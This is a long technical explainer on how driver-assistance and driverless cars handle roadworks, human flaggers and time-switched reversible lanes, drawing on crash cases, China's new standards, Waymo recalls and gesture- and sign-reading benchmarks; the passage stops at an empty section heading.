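The Tongling crash looks like late sensing or late recognition. The system reacted to an obstacle, but nothing in the reported log suggests that it had already recognised that the road was closed and traffic had to change sides. It began slowing when it issued the warning, so another goal probably did not completely override avoiding the barrier. However, the average deceleration was mild, and the software may have limited the braking because its detection was uncertain. The log excerpts do not show how much of the braking came from the system rather than the driver.

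In Tongling, the barrier itself marked the closure, at least at close range, but advance notice would still have helped a great deal. A system that knew about the diversion a kilometre in advance could have slowed down or asked the driver to take over half a minute earlier.

In Chongqing, the evidence suggests that the car failed to sense or recognise the barricades, though this is less certain because its path is unknown. Unlike the car in Tongling, the taxi had no driver responsible for watching the road, only a passenger. Remote assistance usually depends on the car requesting it, and mistaking a trench for open road would not trigger a request or a transition to a minimal risk condition.

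The driver supervising the first car might have prevented the accident, but the system handed over control too late for the driver to do much. A driver-assistance system needs to recognise roadworks early enough for a person to act, or else brake by itself. A driverless car always has to do the braking itself.

### Roadworks in China's driver-assistance standard

China approved its first mandatory national standard for driver-assistance systems, GB 47955-2026, on 27 June 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reported. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology started the work in 2024, before the Tongling crash, according to its statement in the Beijing News report *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). Xiaomi helped to draft the standard, along with BYD, Tesla and many others, according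 to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026).

The ministry's September 2025 consultation draft, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (工业和信息化部, 2025), contains two track tests with roadworks. Both apply to navigation-assisted systems, the type the SU7 was using.

The expressway test has two stages. In the first, the car approaches at the highest speed its driver can set and passes a roadworks sign and then a lane-reduction sign. Testers record its speed 150 metres after the second sign. In the second stage, the car drives at the recorded speed towards a row of cones that closes the road, so a car that slowed for the signs reaches the cones at a lower speed than one that ignored them. Movable barriers close off the inner lane on the opposite side, which suggests a diversion similar to the one at Tongling.

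To pass, the car must not hit anything and the system must still be active. If the system works at night, testers repeat the run in the dark, with background light of no more than 1 lux. They end a run early if a passenger car is one second from the cones and has not started to brake or steer.

The other test uses a road with one lane each way. Cones close the right-hand lane, and a stationary vehicle blocks the left-hand lane beside them. The car again has to avoid both by day, and also by night if the system works at night. This tests whether the car will pull out around a closure without checking that the other lane is free.

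The draft also generally forbids a system to cross a solid line when steering round an obstacle, but makes an exception at roadworks if the system is following cones, signs or a person directing traffic. A planner built to these rules would be allowed to follow a diversion across the old solid lines.

The tests are still easier than many real sites. The road is straight and dry, the lane markings are clear, and the car makes only one run in each condition. A system that failed one run in five, independently each time, would still pass both a day run and a night run 64 percent of the time. On the expressway, it could also pass by stopping in front of the cones, even if it could not identify the diversion route. The draft adds at least 72 hours of testing on public roads, but its list of required road features does not include roadworks.

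The draft does not require roadwork tests for simpler systems, which only keep to a lane or change lanes when the driver asks. This exemption covers many cars. Xinhua reported that 70 percent of new passenger cars in China in 2026 had some form of combined driver assistance, but just over 30 percent had navigation-assisted driving.

The published descriptions of the final standard leave some doubt about whether it kept these tests unchanged. In its statement, the ministry says that China added track scenarios to those in the corresponding United Nations regulation but does not name them. 中财网's *智驾L2L3强标2027落地 产业链发展机遇显著* (2026), a finance site's summary of a broker's report, gives a total of 46 track tests without listing them.

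*L2强标落地*, a Chinese motoring article (王, 2026), reports a requirement that a car travelling at 80 km/h recognise a stationary obstacle 120 metres away and slow down in time. The car would cover that distance in 5.4 seconds, but the SU7 in the Tongling accident, at 116 km/h, would cover it in 3.7. At the SU7's speed, 120 metres would be enough for a system that braked firmly by itself, which needs 104 metres, but not for a driver who took 2.3 seconds to respond.

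The draft standard also tightens supervision of the driver. A system must issue a visual prompt within five seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. Three escalated warnings in 30 minutes lock the driver out of the system for at least half an hour. This lockout might have disabled the SU7's system before the crash, depending on how many alerts it had issued and how far they had escalated.

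Manufacturers of models already on sale have until January 2028 to comply, 王 reported. The draft gives them another year to meet its data-recording rules. Regulators also began drafting rules for car door handles after the Tongling crash, according to Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025).

None of this would have applied to the taxi in Chongqing. A separate standard for more automated vehicles, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). It covers level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and level 4 systems, which do not rely on one. A level 3 system must give the person at least ten seconds to respond, according to the broker's report. At 116 km/h, a car covers 322 metres in that time, nearly three times the longest distance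 consistent with the Tongling log.

Courts may also be able to obtain better evidence than either company has published. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that lets judges order manufacturers and operators to hand over true and complete driving records when the records are needed to establish the cause of a crash. According to NewlyPossible.org's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), the guidance covers both driver assistance and automated driving.

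## Obeying a human flagger

China's draft standard for driver assistance lets a car cross a solid line at roadworks if it is following the instructions of a person directing traffic. The car must first understand those instructions. Cones mark the same route for every approaching driver, but a flagger can hold one car, wave another through and then reverse those instructions by turning a paddle.

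### Waymo's recall over hand signals

Salon (2019) described a Waymo video in which a car detected a dead traffic light, stopped, and then followed the commands of a police officer in a yellow jacket. Waymo (2023) listed handheld signs in construction zones among the challenges it prepared its cars for. Waymo (2024) presented real-time response to first responders' hand signals as a working feature. It added that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had confirmed in closed-course tests that the cars could recognise officers' instructions.

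*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 20 November 2026, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, with eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. It covers junctions where officers or city workers direct traffic by hand, according to *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan).

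Rivers wrote that Waymo had solved one of the two problems in software before it filed and was still working on the other. The solved problem is presumably the hand signals, because Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways as an interim answer to the freeway problem.

"Failed to stay stopped" suggests the cars stopped at first. The software may then have stopped following the instruction too soon, or misclassified a gesture meant for other drivers as permission to go. An officer at a junction often stops traffic on one street with a flat palm while waving cross traffic through with the other hand.

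### Six steps from noticing a person to obeying one

Suppose roadworks close one lane of a two-lane road, and two flaggers, one at each end, take turns letting traffic through the other lane. A driverless car arrives at one end while a resident on the pavement waves to a neighbour. The car has to get six things right, and either the resident or the second flagger can cause it to get each one wrong.

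The car first has to find the flagger. The *Flaggers Handbook*, a Wisconsin guide, tells flaggers to stand alone, keep hold of the paddle and never turn their backs on traffic, all of which makes them easier to pick out. But a resident's moving arms may stand out more than a paddle held still. If a truck hides the near flagger, the car may find only the far one.

The car then has to judge whether the person has authority. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a review of incidents with driverless cars, notes that human drivers rely on uniforms, gestures, flashing lights, barricades and special signs. In the US manual, *Part 6D Flagger Control* requires flaggers to use a paddle, a flag or an automated device, so a worker who only waves is not giving a standard flagger's signal. However, a resident in a reflective cycling jacket can look official from 50 metres away.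 Authority also does not settle which of the two flaggers to follow, because both have it.

Whether the person signalling has authority matters much more for "go" than for "stop". A sensible driver stops when a passer-by waves the car down because there is a trench ahead, even though the passer-by has no legal power over traffic. But obeying a passer-by who waves the car through a red light, a case Hogan raises, could send it into cross traffic.

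The car must also work out whether a signal is meant for it, as the resident's wave is meant for the neighbour. The second flagger's signal is harder to interpret, because a paddle has STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. When the far flagger turns STOP towards the oncoming queue, the SLOW side faces the waiting driverless car. The near flagger keeps showing STOP because the last oncoming vehicles are still in the single lane. If the car took the far paddle as its own signal, it would drive straight at them.

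The vehicle must then interpret the flagger's signal. SLOW means "go, slowly", and the way a hand moves can matter as much as its position. To signal a driver to proceed, a US flagger with a flashlight points it at the vehicle's bumper, moves it slowly towards the open lane and holds it there. Waving the flashlight quickly in a figure of eight means "slow down" or "pay attention". A resident's greeting can look like the gesture for "come on", and a flagger's paddle is briefly unreadable when it is edge-on as the flagger turns it.

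The car then has to store the instruction. The STOP side of the paddle is a red octagon like an ordinary stop sign, but instead of stopping, checking and going, the driver waits until the flagger shows SLOW, even if a truck blocks the view for half a minute. The software needs a stored "held" state that only the flagger who stopped the car, or a colleague who takes over the post, can end. A resident's wave or the SLOW side of the far paddle must not end it. Tandon and colleagues list a 2022 case in San Francisco in which police pulled over a driverless car for driving at night without headlights. After the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again.

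Finally, the car has to act on the signal, even if that means waiting at a green light or crossing a solid line. *Flagger Safety*, an old US training sheet, tells flaggers to avoid hand signals that conflict with traffic lights, but crews cannot always avoid working near a junction. The planner must suspend the normal rule for exactly as long as the flagger's instruction lasts. If it suspends the rule too readily, any resident can wave the car through a red light. Once the near flagger releases the car, it also has to keep going past the far flagger, even if it sees the STOP side of the far flagger's paddle as that flagger releases the other queue.

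Missing a flagger is a failure of sensing or recognition. If a car reads the paddle correctly but still waits for a green light or does not cross a painted line, it wrongly ranks the ordinary traffic rules above the flagger's instructions.

### Turning a body into a skeleton

One way to read gestures is to reduce the person to a stick figure. A detector finds the person in each image, and a second network estimates the positions of points on the body such as the shoulders, elbows and hands. A classifier then assigns a label such as "stop" or "go" based on how those points move.

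*Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiederer, Bouazizi et al., 2020) introduced an early dataset for this approach. Five people in motion-capture suits, without paddles or whistles, directed imaginary traffic at T-junctions and crossroads marked out with coloured discs. The 250 recordings total 140 minutes, and each moment is labelled stop, go, clear or inactive. The inactive stretches include people rubbing their hands and looking at their watches. The actors began with standard European signals and could later improvise.

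The team also labelled the recordings from the viewpoint of each waiting vehicle. A static gesture that means "stop" to one driver can mean "go" to a driver on the cross street, so a classifier that identifies the pose correctly can still give the car the wrong instruction.

The researchers tested eight types of neural network. When they trained on four actors and tested on the fifth, the best network labelled 87 percent of moments correctly. On five video sequences of real traffic direction, where software had to estimate the skeleton from images, the best result was 78 percent, with a spread of about 10 points between training runs. These figures overstate the networks' ability, because the actors were inactive for more than half of the time and a program that always answered "inactive" would have scored almost 60 percent.

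Six years later, *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) applied a simpler version to pedestrians. The Leeds team selected 180 outdoor video clips: 53 of people signalling "stop", 28 "go", 48 thanking or greeting, and 51 with no gesture. Software located 17 points on each body and scaled them by torso size to make people of different heights comparable. The team calculated 76 features from these points, such as a hand's speed and average height. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then predicted which of the four classes applied.

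Positions alone gave 83 percent accuracy, movement alone gave 67 percent, and the two together gave 87 percent. But the combined system recognised only 71 percent of the "stop" gestures, because some looked like waving someone on or saying thank you.

The test was also small. The reported percentages fit a test set of 54 clips, including 17 "stop" gestures, which would mean the system made seven errors, five of them missed stops. With so few clips, the true detection rate for "stop" could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 87 percent. The clips also made the task easier, because each showed one person cropped out of the background, and the team had removed frames from before and after each gesture.

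A classifier that uses skeletons generalizes more easily to new people and places because skeletons leave out clothing and background. But they also leave out the flagger's vest, which is evidence of authority, and the printed word on the paddle, which is usually the clearest part of the message. The system therefore needs another component to detect the vest and read the paddle.

### Asking a vision-language model

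A vision-language model keeps all of that information. A developer gives it several video frames and asks what the person wants the driver to do. In principle, its general training lets it connect the vest, the paddle, the cones and the gesture without a special dataset.

Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested three vision-language models without special training. They filmed one actor against a white wall from one to two metres away. The eight clips lasted one to four seconds each and included "reverse", "follow" and "hail". Two clips combined a stop signal for the test car with a signal to other traffic, as a police officer at a junction might. The models saw eight frames at a time, about a quarter-second of video, and chose from nine labels.

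The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "stop" answers that are right) with recall (the share of real stops that the model finds). They scored the other labels the same way.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions by licensed drivers | 72% | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 52% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 0.14 |

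Two of the models hardly distinguished between gestures. Qwen2 output "stop" 56 times out of 62, and VideoLLaMA2 output "hail" 53 times. A model that nearly always outputs "stop" would look very safe in a test with only stop signals, but it would leave a car stuck at the roadworks. VideoLLaMA3 did better, though it confused "reverse" with "stop". One of the licensed drivers made the same mistake, describing the actor's pushing palms as a signal to stop or slow down.

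The low human score suggests that the test was partly unfair, since a quarter of a second can cut a gesture in half. People scored low even though they knew the whole clip and its title, which gave them an advantage over the models. The sample was also narrow, with one actor in an empty room. The team recorded 18 more videos of police directing traffic at a bike race but did not label them or use them in these tests.

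On real streets, a car must also decide whether someone is signalling to it at all. In *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o frames from 69 short street videos. Pedestrians gestured to the vehicle in 23 of the videos, only looked at it in another 23, and did neither in the rest. The researchers asked the model three versions of the question and took the majority answer.

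The model was wrong or undecided on 21 of the 23 gesture videos. Most of the gestures were small and quick, such as a hand raised to the chest by someone carrying a bag. The model was also wrong or undecided on 26 of the 46 videos without a gesture, usually because a person looked at the car, stood close to it or crossed in front of it. The researchers designed the study to find causes of error, not as a benchmark, and they gave the model 50 frames of each gesture video but only 10 of each of the others.

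*Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) proposes that cars use whistles and sirens to help identify which vehicle a traffic director is gesturing to. It describes vision alone as not yet reliable enough, but its evidence comes from the same two video collections as the study by Bossen and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. All of the named models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how the much stronger models of late 2026 would handle the same clips.

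### What a wrong answer costs

Accuracy counts a missed STOP and a false STOP equally, but a missed STOP can send a car head-on into oncoming traffic, while a false one usually causes only a delay.

Imagine 1,000 encounters with people at the roadside, 200 of whom are signalling STOP. Two classifiers each get 900 right. Suppose a missed STOP causes 100 units of harm (averaged over all misses, most of which do not end in a crash) and a false STOP causes 1.

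| Classifier | Missed STOPs | False STOPs | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 90% | 8,020 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 90% | 2,080 |

Classifier A's errors do almost four times as much harm as B's. These numbers are invented, but the Leeds errors, like A's, lean towards missed stops.

The penalties for wrong decisions also determine how certain a car should be before it stops. If the probability of a STOP signal is p, the average penalty is 100p for driving on and 1 − p for stopping. Stopping has the lower average penalty whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. If a truck is close behind on a fast road, the penalty for a false stop might be 20, which raises the threshold to 20/120, or about 17 percent.

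A car that stopped whenever there was a 1 percent chance of a STOP signal would stop for half the people waving on a shopping street. It should first slow down, as at a suspected work zone, and look again. If each look independently caught 71 percent of STOP signals, three looks would miss between 2 and 3 percent. The real gain is smaller, because a signal that looks like a greeting in one second will probably look like one in the next.

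None of these experiments measured how well a car obeys a flagger. Pedestrians mostly make requests with their bare hands, from nearby and for a second or two, while flaggers give orders, often from farther away, and may hold the same signal for minutes. A flagger's paddle is much easier to read than a pedestrian's half-raised hand, so a car could do badly on pedestrian gestures but well on flaggers. It could also do well on cropped clips but follow the wrong flagger when there are two. A proper test would run from first sight of the flagger to the end of the closure and include both flaggers, interruptions and bystanders.

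### Human drivers misread flaggers too

In a 1982 Texas laboratory study, *Driver Understanding of Work-Zone Flagger Signals*, Huddleston, Richards and Dudek showed 13 signals to 123 motorists, with 23 to 73 people viewing each one. Most drivers understood five of the seven standard signals in the national manual of the time. The two exceptions, "stop traffic" and "alert traffic", both used a flag alone. Drivers generally understood signals with a paddle or hand motions better, which suggests that a printed word removes much of the ambiguity for people too.

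A newer Missouri study, *Evaluation of Automated Flagger Assistance Devices* (Brown, Sun and colleagues, 2018), counted how often a flagger at a rural work zone intervened because a driver had not stopped and waited at the STOP paddle. This happened in 3 of 155 stops, or about 2 percent, and in 9 of 64 runs in a driving simulator. Some of the simulator drivers mistook the paddle for a regular stop sign, which a driverless car's software must also avoid doing.

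The field figure gives a rough target. To show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 2 percent, a driverless car would need to make about 150 independent stops without a failure. The Leeds test apparently had only 17 stop gestures.

### Replacing the flagger with a machine

Road agencies can also change the signal, rather than the car, by putting an automated flagger assistance device at the roadside in the flagger's place. A worker operates it from a safer position. One type shows a mechanical STOP or SLOW sign. The other has a steady red light for stop, a flashing yellow light for go, and a gate arm.

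Construction Equipment Guide reports that Connecticut uses devices with lights and a safety bar in work zones across the state, and that a crew member controls them from a tablet. *ATSSA AFAD Publication Update* (Perry, 2025) presents new industry guidance that updates advice from 2012 to match the current US manual.

The Missouri device had paddles, coloured lights and a large electronic message sign mounted on a truck with a crash cushion. Brown and colleagues compared it with a human flagger over two days, with the device and flagger swapping ends of the site on the second day. On average, drivers approached the device at 23 mph and the flagger at 27 mph, and stopped 61 feet from the device and 50 feet from the flagger. Failures to wait were about equally rare, at 3 in 193 stops. After the signal to go, drivers took 4.4 seconds to react to the device and 1.7 seconds for the flagger, partly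 because the device's paddle turned after its message changed. The study's abstract gives the opposite result, with drivers released 1.3 seconds faster by the device, so the effect on delay remains unclear.

Texas had worse results with simpler equipment. Researchers observed 1,708 stop periods at 20 lane closures in 2010 and 2011, according to the trade magazine Roads & Bridges. No drivers disobeyed the human flaggers. A STOP/SLOW device without a gate arm had 6.7 violations per 100 stops. Adding an arm reduced the rate to between 3.2 and 4, depending on the extra signs, and a device with red and yellow lights and an arm had a rate of 2.2. A worker stopped every violator before they met oncoming traffic, but the researchers stopped testing the device without an arm for safety reasons.

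Some drivers committed violations deliberately. They hesitated at the STOP face, saw the tail of the queue ahead and drove on to catch up with it. Others may have misunderstood the sign. In a separate survey, almost a quarter of those who saw the device with its required "Wait on Stop" sign said they would stop and then go, as at an ordinary stop sign.

A driverless car probably won't try to catch up with a queue, but it could easily make the second mistake, because a red octagon on a post looks even more like an ordinary stop sign than one in a person's hand. The gate arm would also help here, since a car that misreads the sign still detects an obstacle across its lane. A fixed device also removes most of the doubt about authority and gesture. However, the Missouri and Texas trials tested only human drivers, and a police officer who takes over a junction after a power cut will usually have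 only hand signals and a whistle.

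## Streets that change direction by the clock

On some streets, the permitted direction of a lane reverses at set times every working day, often without a flagger to signal the change with a paddle. Local drivers know the hours from habit, but a driverless car has to find them in its map or read them from signs.

### Kinds of reversible road

Some roads become one-way at rush hour. On weekdays, all four lanes of Rock Creek and Potomac Parkway in Washington, DC, run south during the morning rush and north during the afternoon rush, according to Axios' *Rock Creek Parkway reversible lanes could end due to crashes* (2025). The National Park Service's *Highways in Harmony* dates the system to 1937.

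Police officers reverse the lanes by hand. In WTOP's *How US Park Police transform traffic flow during morning, evening rush hours* (2024), an officer arrives at about 3:45 p.m., closes a southbound on-ramp, and sets out a "Do Not Enter" barricade and a row of cones. Just after 4 p.m., another officer leads the first group of northbound cars up the lanes that normally run south.

On other streets, only the centre lane changes direction. Phoenix has used this arrangement on 7th Avenue since 1979 and on 7th Street since 1982. From Monday to Friday, the centre lane carries southbound traffic from 6 to 9 a.m. and northbound traffic from 4 to 6 p.m., according to the City of Phoenix's *7th Street and 7th Avenue Reverse Traffic Lanes*. At all other times, drivers from both directions use it for left turns. Overhead and roadside signs show the hours, but the lane markings stay the same all day.

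Signals above each lane can also set the direction, usually with a green arrow for open and a red X for closed. In contraflow, an authority sends traffic against the normal direction along part of a road, for example to empty a stadium or evacuate a coast before a hurricane. Roadworks can require it too, as with the diverted carriageway at Tongling. Fox 5 DC's *New traffic pattern along northern section of George Washington Memorial Parkway* reported that crews on another Washington parkway built a temporary lane in the median that could change direction between the morning and evening rush hours.

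### Direction as a function of time

An ordinary map stores one direction for each lane. For a reversible lane, it needs a rule that takes the day and time and returns a direction. OpenStreetMap, the free world map that volunteers edit, does this with conditional tags. For a whole street that reverses at the Phoenix hours, the tag would be:

`oneway:conditional = yes @ (Mo-Fr 06:00-09:00); -1 @ (Mo-Fr 16:00-18:00)`

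Here `yes` means one-way in the direction the mapper drew the street, and `-1` means one-way in the opposite direction. Outside those hours, the street's ordinary tag applies. Similar tags can change the number of lanes in each direction, which suits a street where only the centre lane switches.

Lanelet2, an open-source map format for automated driving, divides roads into short pieces of lane called lanelets. Developers attach traffic rules to lanelets through "regulatory elements", such as speed limits or traffic lights, and can mark an element as dynamic if its meaning depends on a condition. They can also define their own types of element, so a reversible lane could have one that stores the timetable and gives the route planner the lane's direction at a given time. The navigation app Waze has a similar feature, and its *Partial restrictions* lists segments that change direction at rush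 hour as one common use.

Small errors in this data can put a car on the wrong side of the road. If a car leaves at 5:50 a.m. and will reach 7th Street at 6:05, its software must look up the direction for 6:05. Most of Arizona also does not observe daylight saving time, so a server that used Denver's time for Phoenix would list the southbound lane as open at 5 a.m., an hour early, all summer.

The map must also show correctly where the reversible lane starts and ends. The city ends the 7th Avenue reversal at about Northern Avenue, but Axios' *Phoenix seeks input on possible changes to "suicide lanes"* (2026) puts the end at Dunlap Avenue, farther north, for both streets. A mapper who relied on the news story would make the 7th Avenue reversal too long. Road authorities could prevent such errors by publishing the rules as data. *Digital twin use cases* (Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen, 2025),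 a report for Europe's national road directors, examines digital traffic regulations for this kind of use.

### One lane through a working day

The table follows the centre lane of 7th Street from the viewpoint of a northbound driverless car.

| Time | Use of the centre lane | What the northbound car may do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6 a.m. | Left turns from both directions | Enter it to turn left |
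| 6–9 a.m. | Southbound through traffic | Only cross it, where left turns are legal |
| 9 a.m.–4 p.m. | Left turns from both directions | Enter it to turn left |
| 4–6 p.m. | Northbound through traffic | Drive along it |
| After 6 p.m. | Left turns from both directions | Enter it to turn left |

The city bans left turns at major junctions during the reverse hours but allows them at driveways and at side streets without signals. A car driving north in the centre lane at 5 p.m. may therefore come up behind a car that has stopped to turn left.

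The lane carries through traffic for only 25 of the week's 168 hours. A map that showed a permanent left-turn lane would be right 85 percent of the time, and a developer who tested only at midday or at weekends would never notice the error.

**The minute of the switch.** At 5:59 a.m., a northbound car may be waiting in the centre lane to turn left. A minute later, a southbound driver may enter the same lane at speed. Two cars 600 feet apart, each travelling at 40 mph towards the other, meet in about five seconds. In a comment to the City of Phoenix, someone who used to work on 7th Street described daily near misses and "stand-offs" at the start of the reverse hours.

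Other drivers' clocks may be several minutes out, so an accurate clock in the driverless car doesn't solve this. The car can instead leave a margin. It could stop using the lane for left turns a few minutes before each reversal begins, and avoid driving along it for the first and last five minutes of each period. The second precaution would keep the car out of the lane for 20 of the 300 minutes a day in which it carries through traffic, or 7 percent.

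The city lists the days as Monday to Friday and doesn't mention public holidays. Read literally, this means the lane reverses on Thanksgiving, which is always a Thursday, but some drivers will assume it doesn't. If the car can't determine which is correct, it can choose a manoeuvre that is legal either way. For example, at 7 a.m. on Thanksgiving, a northbound car that needs to go left can stay out of the centre lane and make three right turns round a block. Once someone confirms the rule, a mapper can add it to OpenStreetMap, whose time format has a code for public holidays.

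Suppose that a crash blocks the northbound lanes at 7:30 a.m. and an officer waves northbound cars into the centre lane. The map and the signs mark that lane as southbound, but an autonomous car has to follow the officer until it is past the crash, without changing its map for the next day. The recall over police hand signals that Rivers reported suggests that Waymo's cars could not yet handle such situations reliably in autumn 2026.

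An override can also last all morning. On Wednesday 2 September 2026, the National Park Service planned to close the northbound side of Rock Creek Parkway from 6 a.m. to 1 p.m. so that a crane could remove a statue at the Kennedy Center. On any stretch where the morning reversal applies, the usual timetable would have sent southbound cars into the closed lanes. The *Notice to the Public for the Partial and Temporary Closures* said that the times could change and that police and barriers would mark the closure on the day.

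To handle a scheduled change of direction, a car mostly needs correct data. A correct timetable covers every working day, whereas better cameras help only where there is a sign to read. An unscheduled change is not in the timetable, so the car has to recognise it from the officer, the barriers and the traffic. The crane case falls between the two, because a notice gave the date but the hours could be confirmed only at the scene.

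### Reading the timetable from a sign

If the map's rule is missing or outdated, the car can try to read the sign. It must extract the hours and direction, then work out which lane they apply to. *Driving by the Rules* (Chang, Xue et al., 2024) introduced MapDR, a benchmark for both tasks. The paper's lead author works at Amap, Alibaba's mapping company.

MapDR contains more than 10,000 video clips from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, with about 400,000 images and 18,000 rules. Each clip shows the approach to one sign, with a frame every two metres and a map of the nearby lanes. The software has to turn the sign into a record with eight fields, including the lane type, permitted vehicles, days and hours. It then links the record to the centreline of each lane the rule governs. A bus-lane sign, for example, might become "buses only, workdays, 7:00–9:00 and 17:00–19:00", linked to the right-hand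 lane. Comparing the time with this record shows that a car may not use that lane at 17:30 on a Tuesday.

A rule counts as correct only if every field is right, and the overall score also requires the correct lane. The table gives this score as F1, which combines precision and recall, as in the gesture tests.

| System | Rules read correctly (precision) | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, with lanes drawn on the image | 89% | 0.392 |
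| RuleVLM | 89% | 0.642 |
| VLE-MEE, with separate modules for signs and lanes | 77% | 0.653 |
| Luo and colleagues' model (2026) | 88% | 0.723 |

The first three results come from Chang and colleagues. Qwen-VL and RuleVLM read signs equally well, but RuleVLM, which has a component that encodes the shape and position of each lane, scores much higher overall. Linking the rule to the lane was therefore a large part of the difficulty.

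*Reasoning to Regulate* (Luo, Yan et al., 2026) improved on this by training a vision-language model to explain its answer before giving it. To write the training explanations, a larger model predicted which lanes a sign governed, then revised its reasoning after it was given the correct answer. The team kept only the explanations from which another model could recover the answer, which left 4,517 from 11,060 examples.

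The explanations alone did not help. Ordinary training on a mix of explained and unexplained examples gave a score of only 0.564, below RuleVLM's. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct fields and lanes raised it to 0.723. The same reinforcement learning without explanations reached 0.671, so both parts contributed.

These averages are a poor guide to performance on reversible lanes. When Chang and colleagues broke down their modular system's results by lane type, it scored zero on all four measures for reversible lanes, which they call tidal-flow lanes, finding none of the rules and none of the links to lanes. The team describes such lanes as scarce in the data, so the zero may rest on only a few test signs, but the scarcity of training examples is also a likely cause of the failure. A later model could gain several points on bus and turning lanes and still fail on every reversible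 lane.

After reading a sign correctly, a car must also retain the rule once it has passed the sign. *Persistent Autoregressive Mapping with Traffic Rules for Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws the lanes and their rules together, one stretch of road at a time, and carries the rules near the edge of each stretch into the next. It scored 0.704 on a version of MapDR with redrawn lanes. That score isn't directly comparable with the others, because the system had to draw the lanes itself.

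Several rules can also apply at once. On 7th Street, a driver has to combine the direction, the hours, the ban on left turns and the exception for driveways. *DriveCombo*, a benchmark for such combinations, reports that models do well on simple single-rule tasks but often fail in more complex situations.

### When clock, sign and traffic disagree

A posted sign is a better guide to the law than a map, which is only a copy of the rule, but the car may have misread the sign. If a fleet's map is right about 99 percent of signs and its sign reader about 72 percent, roughly the best MapDR score, then 1,000 signs would produce about 10 map errors and 280 reading errors, so most disagreements would come from misread signs. The car should therefore keep out of the disputed lane for now and report the mismatch so that a person can check the sign.

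Oncoming traffic doesn't legally determine a lane's direction, but it is strong evidence of it. In a September 2026 letter, *Rock Creek Parkway Recently Becoming an Absolute Mess Mornings!* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), a commuter complained that the parkway's morning one-way period sometimes ended 30 minutes early. This is one person's account, but the risk it describes is plausible. A southbound car that followed the timetable could be in a left-hand lane after police had returned it to northbound traffic.

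Suppose this has happened on 5 percent of mornings by the time the car arrives. If the lane has switched back, the car has a 50 percent chance of seeing an oncoming vehicle in it. If it has not, the chance is 0.1 percent, for a lone driver going the wrong way. These numbers are invented, but they show how unequal the two possible observations are:

- If the car sees an oncoming vehicle, the probability that the lane has switched rises from 5 percent to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.00095), or about 96 percent.
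- If it sees an empty lane, the probability falls only to about 2.6 percent, because the northbound cars may not have arrived yet.

So an empty lane is weak evidence that the lane is safe. In the last half hour of the morning period, a southbound car would do better to stay in one of the two right-hand lanes, which run south during and after the one-way period. In the afternoon, no lane is safe for a southbound car after the switch, so its route should avoid the parkway from well before 4 p.m.

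The car also has to distinguish a reversed street from a driver's mistake. In Phoenix, people sometimes drive the wrong way at rush hour, according to Axios' *Petition urges Phoenix to abolish reversible lanes* (2023). The car can give way to a single wrong-way driver and then carry on. A steady stream of oncoming cars at normal speed suggests that the direction has changed, so the car has to leave the lane. *TF-Lane* (2026) uses the movement of surrounding vehicles to help locate lanes that the cameras cannot see clearly. The same vehicle tracks could also provide evidence of a lane's legal direction, although TF-Lane is not designed to determine it.

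### Waymo's maps and lanes without a timetable

Waymo has said little publicly about reversible lanes. In a description of its mapping, Waymo (2020) listed them among the features it considers in a new city and gave the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. It also described a car in San Francisco that recognised from its map that a street was one-way and yielded to someone driving the wrong way down it. When a car detects that a road has changed, it can reroute itself and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. The description does not explain how a car determines which way a reversible lane runs, or what it does near the time of a switch.

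Timetables may also become less useful. A study that Phoenix completed in 2021 found that removing the reversible lanes would lengthen some journeys by more than 40 percent. It therefore recommended keeping them and suggested considering dynamic lane control. Researchers have also designed controllers that reverse lanes whenever demand shifts. *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* (2026) describes a method that chooses lane directions and speed limits together while keeping every part of the road network reachable.

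With such a controller, a stored timetable would not help, so each car would need to get the current direction from a signal or a live message. The controller would also have to empty a lane before reversing it. At 40 mph, the last car takes 90 seconds to clear a mile of road, and a car waiting to turn left could take much longer.

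## Tests of seeing and driving through work zones

A car can look up the direction of a lane that reverses on schedule, but it usually has to work out a coned-off lane from its sensors. Waymo and Baidu have not published how often their cars do this correctly, so the public figures come from academic benchmarks. According to *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025), earlier research on work zones mainly dealt with perception. Newer benchmarks also test whether software can plan a path past the roadworks, and a few let it drive in simulation.

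### The ROADWork dataset

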